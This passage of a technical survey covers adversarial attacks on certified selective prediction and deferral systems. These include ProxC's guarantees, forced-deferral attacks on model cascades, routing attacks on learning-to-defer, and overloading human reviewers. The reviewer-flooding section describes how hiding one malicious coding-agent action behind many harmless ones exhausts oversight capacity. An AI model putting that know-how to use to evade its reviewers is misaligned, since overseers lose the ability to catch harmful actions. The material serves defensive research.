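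Randomized smoothing can make the same check almost without error. The system classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the majority label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, an attack of size r can't reduce the share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The label keeps its majority if this lower bound is above one half. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, p must be at least 61%. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 50 noisy copies per image to choose the label and another 1,950 to establish that its share was high enough.

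ProxC replaces the 1,950 runs with a cheap test, the proxy, that makes mistakes. A false approval occurs when an attack has changed the prediction and the system accepts it anyway. Write f for the prediction, x for the clean input and x̃ for the attacked one, and let A(x̃) be 1 if the system accepts x̃ and 0 otherwise. ProxC's guarantee is that

P(f(x̃) ≠ f(x) and A(x̃) = 1) ≤ α, for any choice of x̃ in B(x).

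### Conformal risk control

The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed to limit errors other than a missing label. Each example i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) of at most B, which must never increase as the setting λ becomes stricter. The operator picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

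and the expected loss on the next example is then at most α.

An operator who also knew the test example's loss could choose λ′, the smallest value at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The formula above replaces the unknown loss with its maximum, B, so λ is at least as strict as λ′ and the test loss is no higher at λ than at λ′. Since λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the examples, exchangeability makes the test example equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α, so its expected loss at λ is also at most α.

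If the loss is 1 when the prediction set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the method is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues also used the method to limit the share of tumour pixels that a model missed in gut images to 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits.

To account for adversarial attacks, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration loss with the worst loss in the perturbation ball around the example. The proof is unchanged, but finding or bounding that worst loss is as hard as certifying the network.

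### How ProxC sets its threshold

ProxC avoids this problem by adding noise to the proxy's input. The proxy runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves the label if its probability is above λ. Calibration needs a few hundred clean images but no true labels:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the probability that the network gives to the image's label.
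3. Lower the target from α to α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, α′ is 2.7%.
4. Choose the smallest λ at which the number of approved images without a certificate, plus one, is at most α′(n + 1).

With 500 calibration images, the proxy may approve at most 12 that smoothing could not certify.

For each image without a certificate, let β be the probability, over the noise, that the proxy approves the clean image. For certified images, set β to 0, because no attack within the radius can change their prediction. Conformal risk control keeps the average of β at or below α′. An attack can raise β to at most U(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). U is concave, so the average of U(β) is at most U(α′), which equals α. This is RCP1's argument with the inequalities reversed, and it too needs fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

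The published algorithm doesn't quite match this proof. The bound U applies to a fixed test of the noisy image, but the algorithm's test also depends on the label. Calibration checks the probability of the clean image's label, while the deployed system checks the probability of the label it assigns to the image it receives, and in a false approval these labels differ. Suppose the network gives an uncertified image its usual label on 51% of noisy copies, with probability 0.6, and a wrong label on the other 49%, with probability 0.99. At λ = 0.9, calibration would never count this image, yet a small attack that changed the majority label would get the wrong label approved about half the time. The operator can close the gap by counting an uncertified calibration image whenever any label's probability is above λ, which may make the threshold stricter. The proof also doesn't account for the chance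 that a close vote of 50 copies differs from the true majority.

ProxC-A, a variant that requires less computation, avoids both problems by taking the label and the approval from the same noisy run. Its calibration counts approved images whose noisy prediction differs from the clean one, so it needs no smoothing certificate. But the system has to act on the label of a single noisy copy of the image.

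### Results on ImageNet

An operator can use the proxy alone, or fall back on full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an image. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested both options on a ResNet50 with r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%.

| Method | Accepted | Accepted without a smoothing certificate | Runs per image to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | – | 1,950 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 |
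| Proxy with fallback | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 |

These are rates on clean images. The proxy alone accepts about three quarters of the images that smoothing certifies. The extra images that the fallback accepts beyond smoothing are exactly the 2.29% that have no certificate. An image that the proxy approves never reaches the full check, so the fallback recovers smoothing's acceptance rate but not its guarantee for each image.

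Choosing the label takes another 50 runs, so the proxy alone actually cuts the total from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of about 39. The figure of 779 runs for the fallback is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images, but an acceptance rate of 56.11% implies a rejection rate of 43.9%, which would take about 857 runs.

The proxy does worse at larger radii. At r = 0.5 it accepts 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for smoothing, and the fallback is only 1.3 times as fast as smoothing. At r = 0.75 the proxy accepts no images. The corrected target α′ is 0.08% at that radius, so the proxy would need about 1,200 calibration images before it could accept any, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. A version with heavier calibration, ProxC-H, estimates β separately for each calibration image from up to 20,000 noisy copies, so it doesn't have to assume the worst case for how β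 varies between images. On a vision transformer at r = 0.75, it accepted 38.9% of images, still using one run per certification.

On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked the test images, using an attack designed to break randomized smoothing. At r = 0.12, ProxC's measured false-approval rate was 0.69%, far below 5%. An attack that also tried to raise the proxy's score might cause more false approvals.

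### Results on text

The language experiment used RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. The noise deletes each token (a word or part of a word) with a fixed probability d, and the smoothing certificate covers any r edits.

The proxy's guarantee behind these results covers up to r deleted tokens, not r inserted tokens as Zargarbashi and colleagues claim. Their formula for insertions, under which an attack can raise the approval probability from β to at most β/dʳ, is wrong. If the proxy approves only texts containing a certain word, a text without that word has β = 0, so the formula implies that no insertion can raise its approval probability. But inserting the word raises it to 1 − d, the probability that the noise leaves the word in. The formula is right for deletions. If an attacker removes r tokens, the noise would have removed the same tokens from the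 clean text with probability dʳ, so β is at least dʳ times the approval probability after the attack.

| Tokens r | Smoothing certifies | Proxy accepts | Accepted without a certificate | As a share of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

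At r = 5, nearly three quarters of the accepted texts had no certificate, although the error rate was within the 5% limit. Some of these texts may still be safe, since smoothing can fail to certify a text even when no attack could change the result.

### Five per cent of what

The last column is so high because α limits false approvals as a share of all inputs. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call risk measured this way marginal deployment risk and distinguish it from selective deployment risk, their version of selective risk. They recommend the marginal kind for an operator with a fixed budget for total harm, and the selective kind for one who wants to accept only low-risk cases.

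An operator who acts on accepted predictions will usually want the selective guarantee, which bounds the error rate among those predictions. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the bound is α divided by the acceptance rate. On ImageNet this is 5% / 56.11%, or about 9%. At r = 0.5 the bound is 17%, and for text at r = 5 it is above 100%. These figures use the acceptance rate on clean inputs, and the bound rises if an attack lowers that rate.

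Conformal risk control can't limit the selective rate directly, because that rate is a ratio of two averages and can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds the ratio itself and at the same time guarantees a minimum acceptance rate. Its theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it would need a further step like ProxC's to cover attacked inputs.

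An attacker cares about a third rate, the chance of approval once the attack has changed the prediction. If attacks can change the prediction on a share ρ of inputs, this chance can be as high as α/ρ. With α = 5% and ρ = 10%, half of the changed predictions could be approved. Zargarbashi and colleagues considered limiting this rate but decided against it because, when ρ is small, the estimate would depend on very few calibration images.

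### An attacker who picks the starting input

ProxC's guarantee also averages over clean inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. The attacker may change each input in the worst possible way, but doesn't choose which input to start from. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this assumption.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a threat model should specify who chooses the starting point. They cite earlier work on spam that distinguishes a spammer who needs to get one particular message through a filter from one who would be happy with any message. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to show that match, whereas malware can take any form that still does its job.

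An average of 5% allows the attack to succeed every time on one input in 20 and never on the rest. An attacker who knows the network's weights can privately run the attack and the proxy on many images and submit only those that work. Nearly every submission could then be a false approval. On ImageNet, about one clean image in 44 was approved without a certificate, so candidates would not be hard to find, even if some turned out to be robust. Full smoothing doesn't have this weakness, because its certificate holds for each image separately.

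On CIFAR-10, such an attacker would look at the classes and scores where approved images most often lack a certificate. At r = 0.12, 12.4% of approved deer images had no certificate, compared with 3.8% of approved ships. Among images with a proxy score between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, 10% to 11% were approved without a certificate, compared with 0.1% in the top tenth of scores.

If one request in 200 is harmful, false approvals would make up only 0.5% of requests even if every attack on the assistant succeeded. To even out the protection across classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class. But the system has to choose the threshold based on the predicted class, which the attack has changed in a false approval. An attacker could therefore aim for the class with the most lenient threshold. Using the strictest threshold for every input would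 prevent this, but the system would accept fewer predictions.

As with RCP1, an attacker can also resubmit the same image, hoping for more favourable noise. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend using the same noise for every prediction, and found that this barely affected the robustness of smoothing when smoothing averaged over more than about five copies. This doesn't suit ProxC, whose proxy uses one copy and needs fresh noise, so its operator would have to limit repeated attempts instead.

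A one-run certificate that holds for every image would avoid these problems. The best one that Zargarbashi and colleagues list for ImageNet is LipNeXt, a very large network with a limited Lipschitz constant, which certified and correctly classified 41.2% of images at about the same radius. ProxC reached 48.5%, but on a different network and with the weaker guarantee. LipNeXt's result is probably more useful against an attacker who can choose the starting image, even though its percentage is lower.

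### Unchanged but wrong

A false approval requires a changed prediction, so a prediction that was wrong from the start never counts as one. On ImageNet, the proxy accepted 56.11% of clean images, but only 48.53% were both accepted and correctly classified, so about one in seven accepted predictions was wrong without any attack. For full smoothing, the share was one in five.

An operator with labelled calibration data could limit wrong answers directly. In step 4 of the calibration, an approved image would then count against the limit unless smoothing had certified it and its predicted label was correct. The same proof would show that the system accepts a wrong answer, attacked or not, on at most a fraction α of inputs. This would require a much stricter threshold, because wrong answers that the proxy accepts already make up 7.6% of all clean ImageNet images at r = 0.14, and calibration allows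 only 2.7%. To keep the current threshold, the operator would have to raise α from 5% to at least 12%.

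## Attacks that make a system defer too often

An attacker can also make the system defer on an input it would handle correctly, by making that input look uncertain. The answer may still be right, but the operator pays unnecessarily for a stronger model or a reviewer's time.

### Forcing a cascade to call its strong model

A cascade sends each query to a cheap, weak model first. If the weak model's confidence score reaches a threshold, the cascade returns that model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the query to an expensive, strong model. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer questions about images. Their attacker is a user who wants the strong model's answer to every question, at the provider's expense.

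They set the threshold to defer a given share of clean training questions, such as 10%, and kept it fixed. They tried three confidence scores: the probability of the answer letter, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the response, and the word overlap between five sampled responses.

The attacker can read the weak model's token probabilities but doesn't know which score or threshold the cascade uses. The attack therefore makes the probabilities themselves less concentrated:

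1. Shrink each image to leave a 16-pixel border, about 14% of the picture.
2. Record the weak model's response to the clean image, and its raw outputs for each token.
3. Divide the raw outputs by 3 or 4 before the softmax. This flattens the probabilities but keeps their order.
4. Adjust the border until the model's probabilities on bordered images match the flattened ones.

The same border then works on new images, and it leaves the picture inside it visible to the strong model. At most threshold settings, the system sent nearly all attacked questions to the strong model. On MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures, the attack lowered one weak model's average probability for the answer letter from 0.87 to 0.04.

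The attack also raised accuracy. With a threshold meant to defer 10% of questions, one cascade went from 74.4% to 89.7% on MMBench, another set of picture questions, though the test had only 117 items. An operator who monitored accuracy would see nothing wrong. The deferral rate might not reveal much either, since it would rise only from 10% to 10.9% if one question in 100 had the border.

Compressing the image as a JPEG, adding noise and reducing the number of colours did not reliably stop the attack. Liu and colleagues did not test cropping, which would remove the border. But a version of the attack that changed the whole image still reached 86.3% accuracy on MMBench, so cropping would probably not stop a determined attacker.

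The cost to the operator depends on how much the cascade was saving. If the weak model costs w per query, the strong one s, and the cascade normally defers a share d, forcing every query through multiplies the cost by

(w + s) / (w + d·s).

With s = 10w, the factor is 2.2 for a cascade that defers 40% of queries and 5.5 for one that defers 10%.

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked text cascades with a suffix optimized against both the weak model and the module that decides whether to defer. Token cost rose by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. On a set of news headlines, the average cost rose from 13.4 to 22.5 units, and accuracy fell from 78% to 63%. Three filters that remove suspicious text reduced the average cost to between 17.4 and 20.4 units. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped 78.5% of these attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of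 benign inputs.

Sun and colleagues also write that their attack raised costs in cascades built on models available only through an API. But their table shows that costs in those cascades fell by 15% to 45%, because the suffixes they reused were the kind that stops wrong answers from reaching the strong model. The tests therefore don't show that an attacker can raise the cost of such a cascade.

### Sending a query to the wrong expert

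In learning to defer, a system can pass a query to one or more experts. A network called the rejector scores the main model and each expert, and the system sends the query to whichever has the highest score. With a single expert, this is the same as applying a threshold of zero to the difference between the two scores.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on the rejector. An untargeted attack changes the input to raise the rejector's loss, which tends to send the query to someone who will get it wrong. A targeted attack sends the query to an expert the attacker chooses, perhaps a weak one or a partner who is paid per query.

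They tested both on CIFAR-100 with a main model and three simulated experts. The third expert could recognise only five of the 100 classes. The attacks affected only the routing, not the answers. The table gives percentage accuracy, including results for SARD, the training method they propose as a defence.

| | No attack | Untargeted | Sent to main model | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 | Sent to expert 3 |
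|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rejector | 72.8 | 17.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |
| Rejector trained with SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| Accuracy of the chosen agent alone | – | – | 61.0 | 53.9 | 45.1 | 5.8 |

With the ordinary rejector, accuracy under most targeted attacks almost equals that of the agent the attacker chose, working alone, so the attacker probably controlled nearly all the routing.

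SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral) adds a penalty to the rejector's training loss. For each agent, SARD searches for the permitted change to the image that most alters the gaps between that agent's score and the others', and penalizes how much those gaps change. On CIFAR-100, changes to the image were at most 8/255 per pixel value.

The guarantee is about training. Let ε₀ be the main model's excess error over the best possible model, and ε₁ the rejector's excess training loss. For the loss used in the tests, and if the rejector and model can represent any function, the excess deferral loss under attack is at most

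ε₀ + ln 2 · ε₁.

Training that brings both terms close to zero therefore brings the system close to the best achievable performance under attack. The theorem doesn't certify any particular query or establish how good that performance is. For SARD's own loss, ε₁ may stay above zero even after perfect training, because the theorem compares that loss with the minimum of a smaller one.

A system that never defers has no routing to attack, so its accuracy stays at the main model's 61.0%. If a share q of queries is under untargeted attack, accuracy in percent is 72.8 − 55.6q with the ordinary rejector and 67.0 − 17.2q with SARD. The ordinary rejector is therefore the most accurate option up to q = 15%, SARD from 15% to 35%, and never deferring above 35%. SARD did better at predicting Californian house prices, where its error was 0.17 to 0.18 with or without an attack, compared with 0.27 for the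 main model alone.

These accuracies don't reflect the experts' workload, because the CIFAR-100 tests set no penalty for consulting an expert. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacks and the defence to systems that train the predictor and the deferral rule together. It lists needless deferral, where the predictor was already accurate enough, as one of the harms an attacker can cause.

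### Enlarging the prediction set

A system that acts only on single-label prediction sets defers whenever an attacker gets a second label into the set. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed OPSA (Optimal Size Attack) to make sets as large as possible. Within a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, it searches for the change that maximizes

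Σ over labels k of σ((f_k − f_y)/T),

where f_k is the network's output for label k, y is the true label, T is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The sum is a soft count of the labels that score above the true one. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or the coverage target, because any set that contains the true label also contains every label that scores higher.

Suppose the network gives the true label a probability of 50% and three wrong labels 20%, 16% and 14%. An ordinary attack might change these to 25%, 60%, 8% and 7%, while OPSA might change them to 22%, 27%, 26% and 25%. If a label needs at least 20% to enter the prediction set, the set contains two labels after the ordinary attack and four after OPSA.

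OPSA increased the average prediction set from 1.51 labels to 4.02 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method, while coverage stayed at about 90%. Projected gradient descent with 40 steps reached 3.97, so OPSA's special objective added little.

Coverage held because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. Against a threshold set on clean images, OPSA might push the true label out of the set, since lowering that label's score, f_y, also raises the sum OPSA maximizes. An attacker who wanted such a system to defer would do better to maximize the number of labels that score above its actual threshold.

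The defence, OPSA-AT, trains the network to produce small prediction sets in much the same way as robust conformal training (RCT), but on images attacked with OPSA. Under OPSA, its sets averaged 3.11 labels on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on CIFAR-100, where the improvement over TRADES (32.3) was negligible. Under 10-step projected gradient descent on CIFAR-100, its sets were larger than those from TRADES. Training on 100 batches of CIFAR-10 took 1,642 seconds, about five times as long as with TRADES.

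Certified prediction sets can make this kind of attack easier. RSCP raises its threshold from q to q + M, where M is the most an attacker can move a score. The attacker can also lower a wrong label's score by M, so the label can enter the set if its clean score is at most q + 2M. In the earlier example, with q = 0.90 and ε/σ = 0.5, the attacker could bring in labels with an average score of up to 0.989, compared with 0.963 if the threshold had stayed at q. An operator can bound the damage by counting the labels with clean scores of at most q + 2M, because an attacker cannot produce a larger set than that.

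### Overloading the reviewer

A strong model can usually handle more queries if the operator pays for them, but a human reviewer has a fixed number of hours. Suppose the assistant receives 400 ordinary requests a day, and its reviewer can handle 100 cases. A threshold that accepts 80% of ordinary requests sends the reviewer the other 80. An attacker then adds 200 requests that score below the threshold. If the reviewer can't distinguish these from ordinary requests and picks cases at random, they will read only 36% of the queue and miss, on average, 51 of the 80 ordinary cases.

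If the unread cases wait, the backlog grows by 180 a day. If the system refuses them, the attacker has denied service to legitimate users, and if it approves them, it approves any harmful requests among them. The reviewer could also hurry through the whole queue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a capacity C and then tires, catching a dangerous case at position n in the queue with probability

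max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·(n − C)), for n > C.

With C = 100, the reviewer misses 80% of harmful cases from the 140th onwards. The last column of the table applies this formula to a harmful case at a random place in the queue.

| Ordinary requests accepted | Attacker's cases | Queue | Share read at normal pace | Ordinary cases unread | Harmful case missed if the reviewer hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
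| 80% | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 200 | 280 | 36% | 51 | 46% |
| 60% | 200 | 360 | 28% | 116 | 53% |
| 40% | 0 | 240 | 42% | 140 | 40% |
| 40% | 200 | 440 | 23% | 185 | 58% |

Raising the threshold to stop harmful requests that look safe therefore makes the overload worse. At the strictest threshold in the table, the reviewer is overloaded even without an attack. An attacker also needs less skill and fewer requests at a stricter threshold. An attacker who copies ordinary requests unchanged would need 1,000 of them to create 200 extra cases at the 80% threshold, but 333 at the 40% threshold.

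Turan simulated the same trade-off with 125 actions proposed by a coding agent and a reviewer with a capacity of 50. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones, compared with 22% when only 72% of actions were sent. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one had fitted to real reviewers.

In a second simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, and the reviewer had capacity for 25 escalated actions. The stricter guard escalated 88% of harmless actions and used up that capacity after 28 of them. The looser guard escalated 26% and used it up after 96. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the stricter guard and never against the looser one. After about 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time against either. The simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the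 reviewer, but a looser guard is more likely to let it run without review.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that when load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows only linearly, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. The paper recommends limiting the load that reaches reviewers. If the assistant's 80 daily deferrals grew by 5% a month, one reviewer would be overloaded after five months, and two would be overloaded after 19 months.

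The operator could instead allow each sender five deferred cases a day. The attacker would then need 40 accounts to add 200, but the cap doesn't limit how long each case takes to read. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes floods of many requests from floods of complex ones, and notes that rate limits are unlikely to help with the complex kind. With four accounts, an attacker could send 20 cases that each take ten times as long as usual, and take up as much of the reviewer's time as 200 ordinary ones.

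## Attackers not confined to small changes

A harmful request written from scratch has no clean original, so a norm-ball certificate doesn't cover it. Enlarging the ball doesn't help. If it were large enough to reach from ordinary requests to every harmful one, any request the assistant received could have started as either kind, so the prediction set would always have to contain both labels.

Real attackers often don't limit themselves to small changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues of explicit images that spammers had altered to get past filters. The spammers used obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture.

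A defender can avoid assuming a limit on how much an attacker can change an input by comparing a whole batch of inputs with the training data, by adjusting the threshold as true labels arrive, or by modelling how people will respond to the decision rule.

### Judging a batch of inputs together

An attacker can defeat any threshold applied to each input separately by finding one input that the system accepts and gets wrong, then sending it repeatedly. The error rate on the attacker's traffic is then 100%, however rare such inputs were in testing. But the repeated inputs form a cluster, which a system can detect if it examines many inputs together before deciding.

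Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples of ordinary inputs. Then n new ordinary inputs arrive, and an attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm replaces as many of them as they like with anything at all. The learner sees the resulting batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, the accepted errors make up at most a share ε* of the batch, and the learner's rule would reject at most a share ε* of the n ordinary inputs, where

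ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension of the rules the learner considers, the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. A cut-off on a line, with "harmful" above it, has d = 1, because it can label one point either way but can't label the lower of two points harmful and the higher one safe. A linear rule on nine features has d = 10.

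The method needs a lot of data. With d = 10, δ = 1%, 10,000 labelled examples and 10,000 test inputs, ε* is 17%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general, because the best possible limit shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Without an attacker, it shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

The operator can also reduce errors by rejecting more inputs. With a million inputs of each kind and d = 10, limiting errors to 1% of the batch means rejecting up to 4.2% of ordinary inputs, and limiting them to 0.1% means rejecting up to 42%. The stricter limit may be necessary if harmful requests are rare.

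### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

The algorithm behind the theorem, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train h to fit all the training labels.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
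4. Otherwise, stop and accept the rest.

Suppose each request has a single suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the true rule is that requests above 45 are harmful. The highest safe training example scores 40 and the lowest harmful one scores 60, so h puts its cut-off at 50. An attacker finds a harmful request that scores 48 and sends 30 copies of it in a batch of 1,000. A cut-off of 41 fits the training data just as well but would classify all 30 copies as harmful. With ε = 1%, Rejectron therefore rejects everything between 41 and 50. If the attacker had sent only eight copies, and no other requests had scored in that range, Rejectron would have accepted them.

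The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on every training input, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When Rejectron stops, no candidate, including the true rule, disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, so h is wrong on at most that share.

Rejectron limits how many ordinary inputs it rejects by never rejecting a training input, since new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution. A complicated enough rejected region could still avoid every training input and contain many new ones. But each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which limits how complicated the region can be.

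This also limits the attacks in the previous section that cause needless deferral, because no choice of test inputs can make Rejectron reject more than the stated share of ordinary inputs. However, the attacker's own rejected inputs would still fill the reviewer's queue.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. Half of the test set was ordinary. For the other half, they took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, the network that learns which inputs to accept, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the attacked test. The second figure is too high for a test set that was half ordinary, so it probably describes the copies alone. The simplified method trained a classifier to tell test images from training images and rejected whatever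 looked like a test image. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. But thousands of near-identical copies are easy to recognise, so an attacker who wrote 3,000 different requests would be a harder test.

### Assumptions and computing cost

Rejectron's proof assumes that some rule in the class labels every input correctly, and that the same rule applies in training and testing. If the best rule is wrong on 2% of inputs in both training and testing, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 5%. The formula is also of little use for large neural networks, because their VC dimension is usually at least proportional to the number of weights. With a VC dimension d of one million, a limit of 10% would require about seven billion labelled examples.

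The batch must also be complete before the system decides. An assistant that answers immediately can't wait for a full batch, but its operator could run the algorithm every night and have a person review the requests it rejects.

Step 2 can be very slow to compute. It relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this procedure with an easier one. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that h labels safe from those it labels harmful. Within each group, it repeatedly trains a classifier to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects whatever the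 classifier flags.

Kalai and Kanade also prove that the problem can't be made much easier than this. Even for rules such as "harmful if A, B and C all hold", an efficient solution would give an efficient way to learn, from random examples, any combination of such rules joined by "or". Whether that can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

Klivans and colleagues show that rejecting a suspicious batch as a whole is no easier than picking out the bad inputs, if the training data can have any distribution. Their proof turns a method for rejecting batches into one for rejecting inputs. Whenever the method rejects a batch, it has found some difference between test and training data. The learner can combine many such differences to divide all possible inputs into regions, then reject the regions that contain almost only test inputs.

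Two methods avoid this difficulty for linear rules. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for normally distributed training data, although its running time grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks. Klivans and colleagues allow any distribution, but their learner must be able to request labels for inputs of its choice before the test batch arrives. An operator who pays people to label texts could meet this requirement.

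### Abstaining on one input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a batch. In its model, an attacker can insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. For each input, the system predicts a label or abstains, and then learns the true label. A wrong prediction counts as an error on any input, while an abstention counts as one only on an ordinary input. The system never finds out which inputs are ordinary.

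If a system had to make a prediction for every input, an attacker could make it wrong every time. For example, if a cut-off on a line separates safe scores from harmful ones, the attacker would keep choosing points between the highest known safe score and the lowest known harmful one, where either label is still possible.

The best result so far comes from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T inputs and for any β > 0 that the operator chooses,

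mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

expected abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T/β.

With d = 10, a million inputs and β = T, the system makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on two ordinary inputs on average, no matter how many of the million are hostile. The attacker may see everything that has happened so far before choosing the next input.

To achieve this, the system keeps track of every rule that fits the labels seen so far. It measures the remaining uncertainty as

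Θ = Σ (from k = 0 to d) β^k · ρ_k,

where ρ_k is the probability that the remaining rules can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it works out what Θ would become under each label. If both values would still be large, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value. A wrong prediction leaves the smaller value, which cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, there can be only so many wrong predictions.

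*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that without knowledge of the distribution, mistakes and ordinary abstentions together can grow as fast as √T, even for a class with d = 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method for this setting that covers every class with a finite VC dimension, but its mistakes grew as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced both mistakes and abstentions to about √(dT), the best possible rate. Leaving aside constants, that is about 3,200 of each for d = 10 and a million inputs.

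However, this result assumes that the attacker fixes all the hostile inputs in advance. For attackers who adapt, Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee only for certain classes of rules, and it can be very weak. For linear rules on p features, it includes a term p⁵ · (ln T)⁵. With ten features and a million inputs, that term is about 50 billion, so the guarantee is vacuous.

These methods also need the right labels. Blanchard and colleagues extend their results to systems that learn the true label only when they predict. The assistant has the opposite problem, because a person labels the requests it defers but nobody may ever check the ones it acts on.

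### Recalibrating after every answer

If true labels do arrive, conformal prediction can also work without exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès proposed an online version in 2021 that keeps adjusting the error level used for calibration. A simpler variant adjusts the threshold q directly after each input:

q_next = q + η · (m − α),

where m is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 if not, and η is a step size. With α = 10%, a miss raises q by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so nine hits cancel one miss.

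Over T inputs, these changes add up to η times the difference between the number of misses and αT. But q can't drift far. With nonconformity scores between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 lets every label into the set, so there are no misses and q falls. A threshold below 0 lets none in, so every input is a miss and q rises. The total change in q is therefore at most 1 + η, and

|share of misses − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηT).

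With η = 0.05 and 1,000 inputs, coverage is within 2.1 percentage points of its target. This holds for any sequence, even if an attacker sees the threshold before choosing each input.

But the guarantee doesn't restrict which inputs the system misses. At 90% coverage, the system can miss 100 of 1,000 inputs. If 950 are ordinary and 50 are attacks, it could miss all 50 attacks and 50 of the ordinary inputs. Its coverage would then be 94.7% on ordinary inputs, 0% on attacks and exactly 90% overall.

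A system could even reach 90% coverage by returning every label for nine inputs and no label for the tenth. The MVP algorithm, introduced by Bastani, Gupta and colleagues in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), prevents this. It keeps coverage close to the target among the inputs that received each threshold, so loose thresholds can't make up for strict ones. It does the same within each group the operator defines in advance, even if the groups overlap. Like the simpler method, MVP works when an attacker chooses the sequence.

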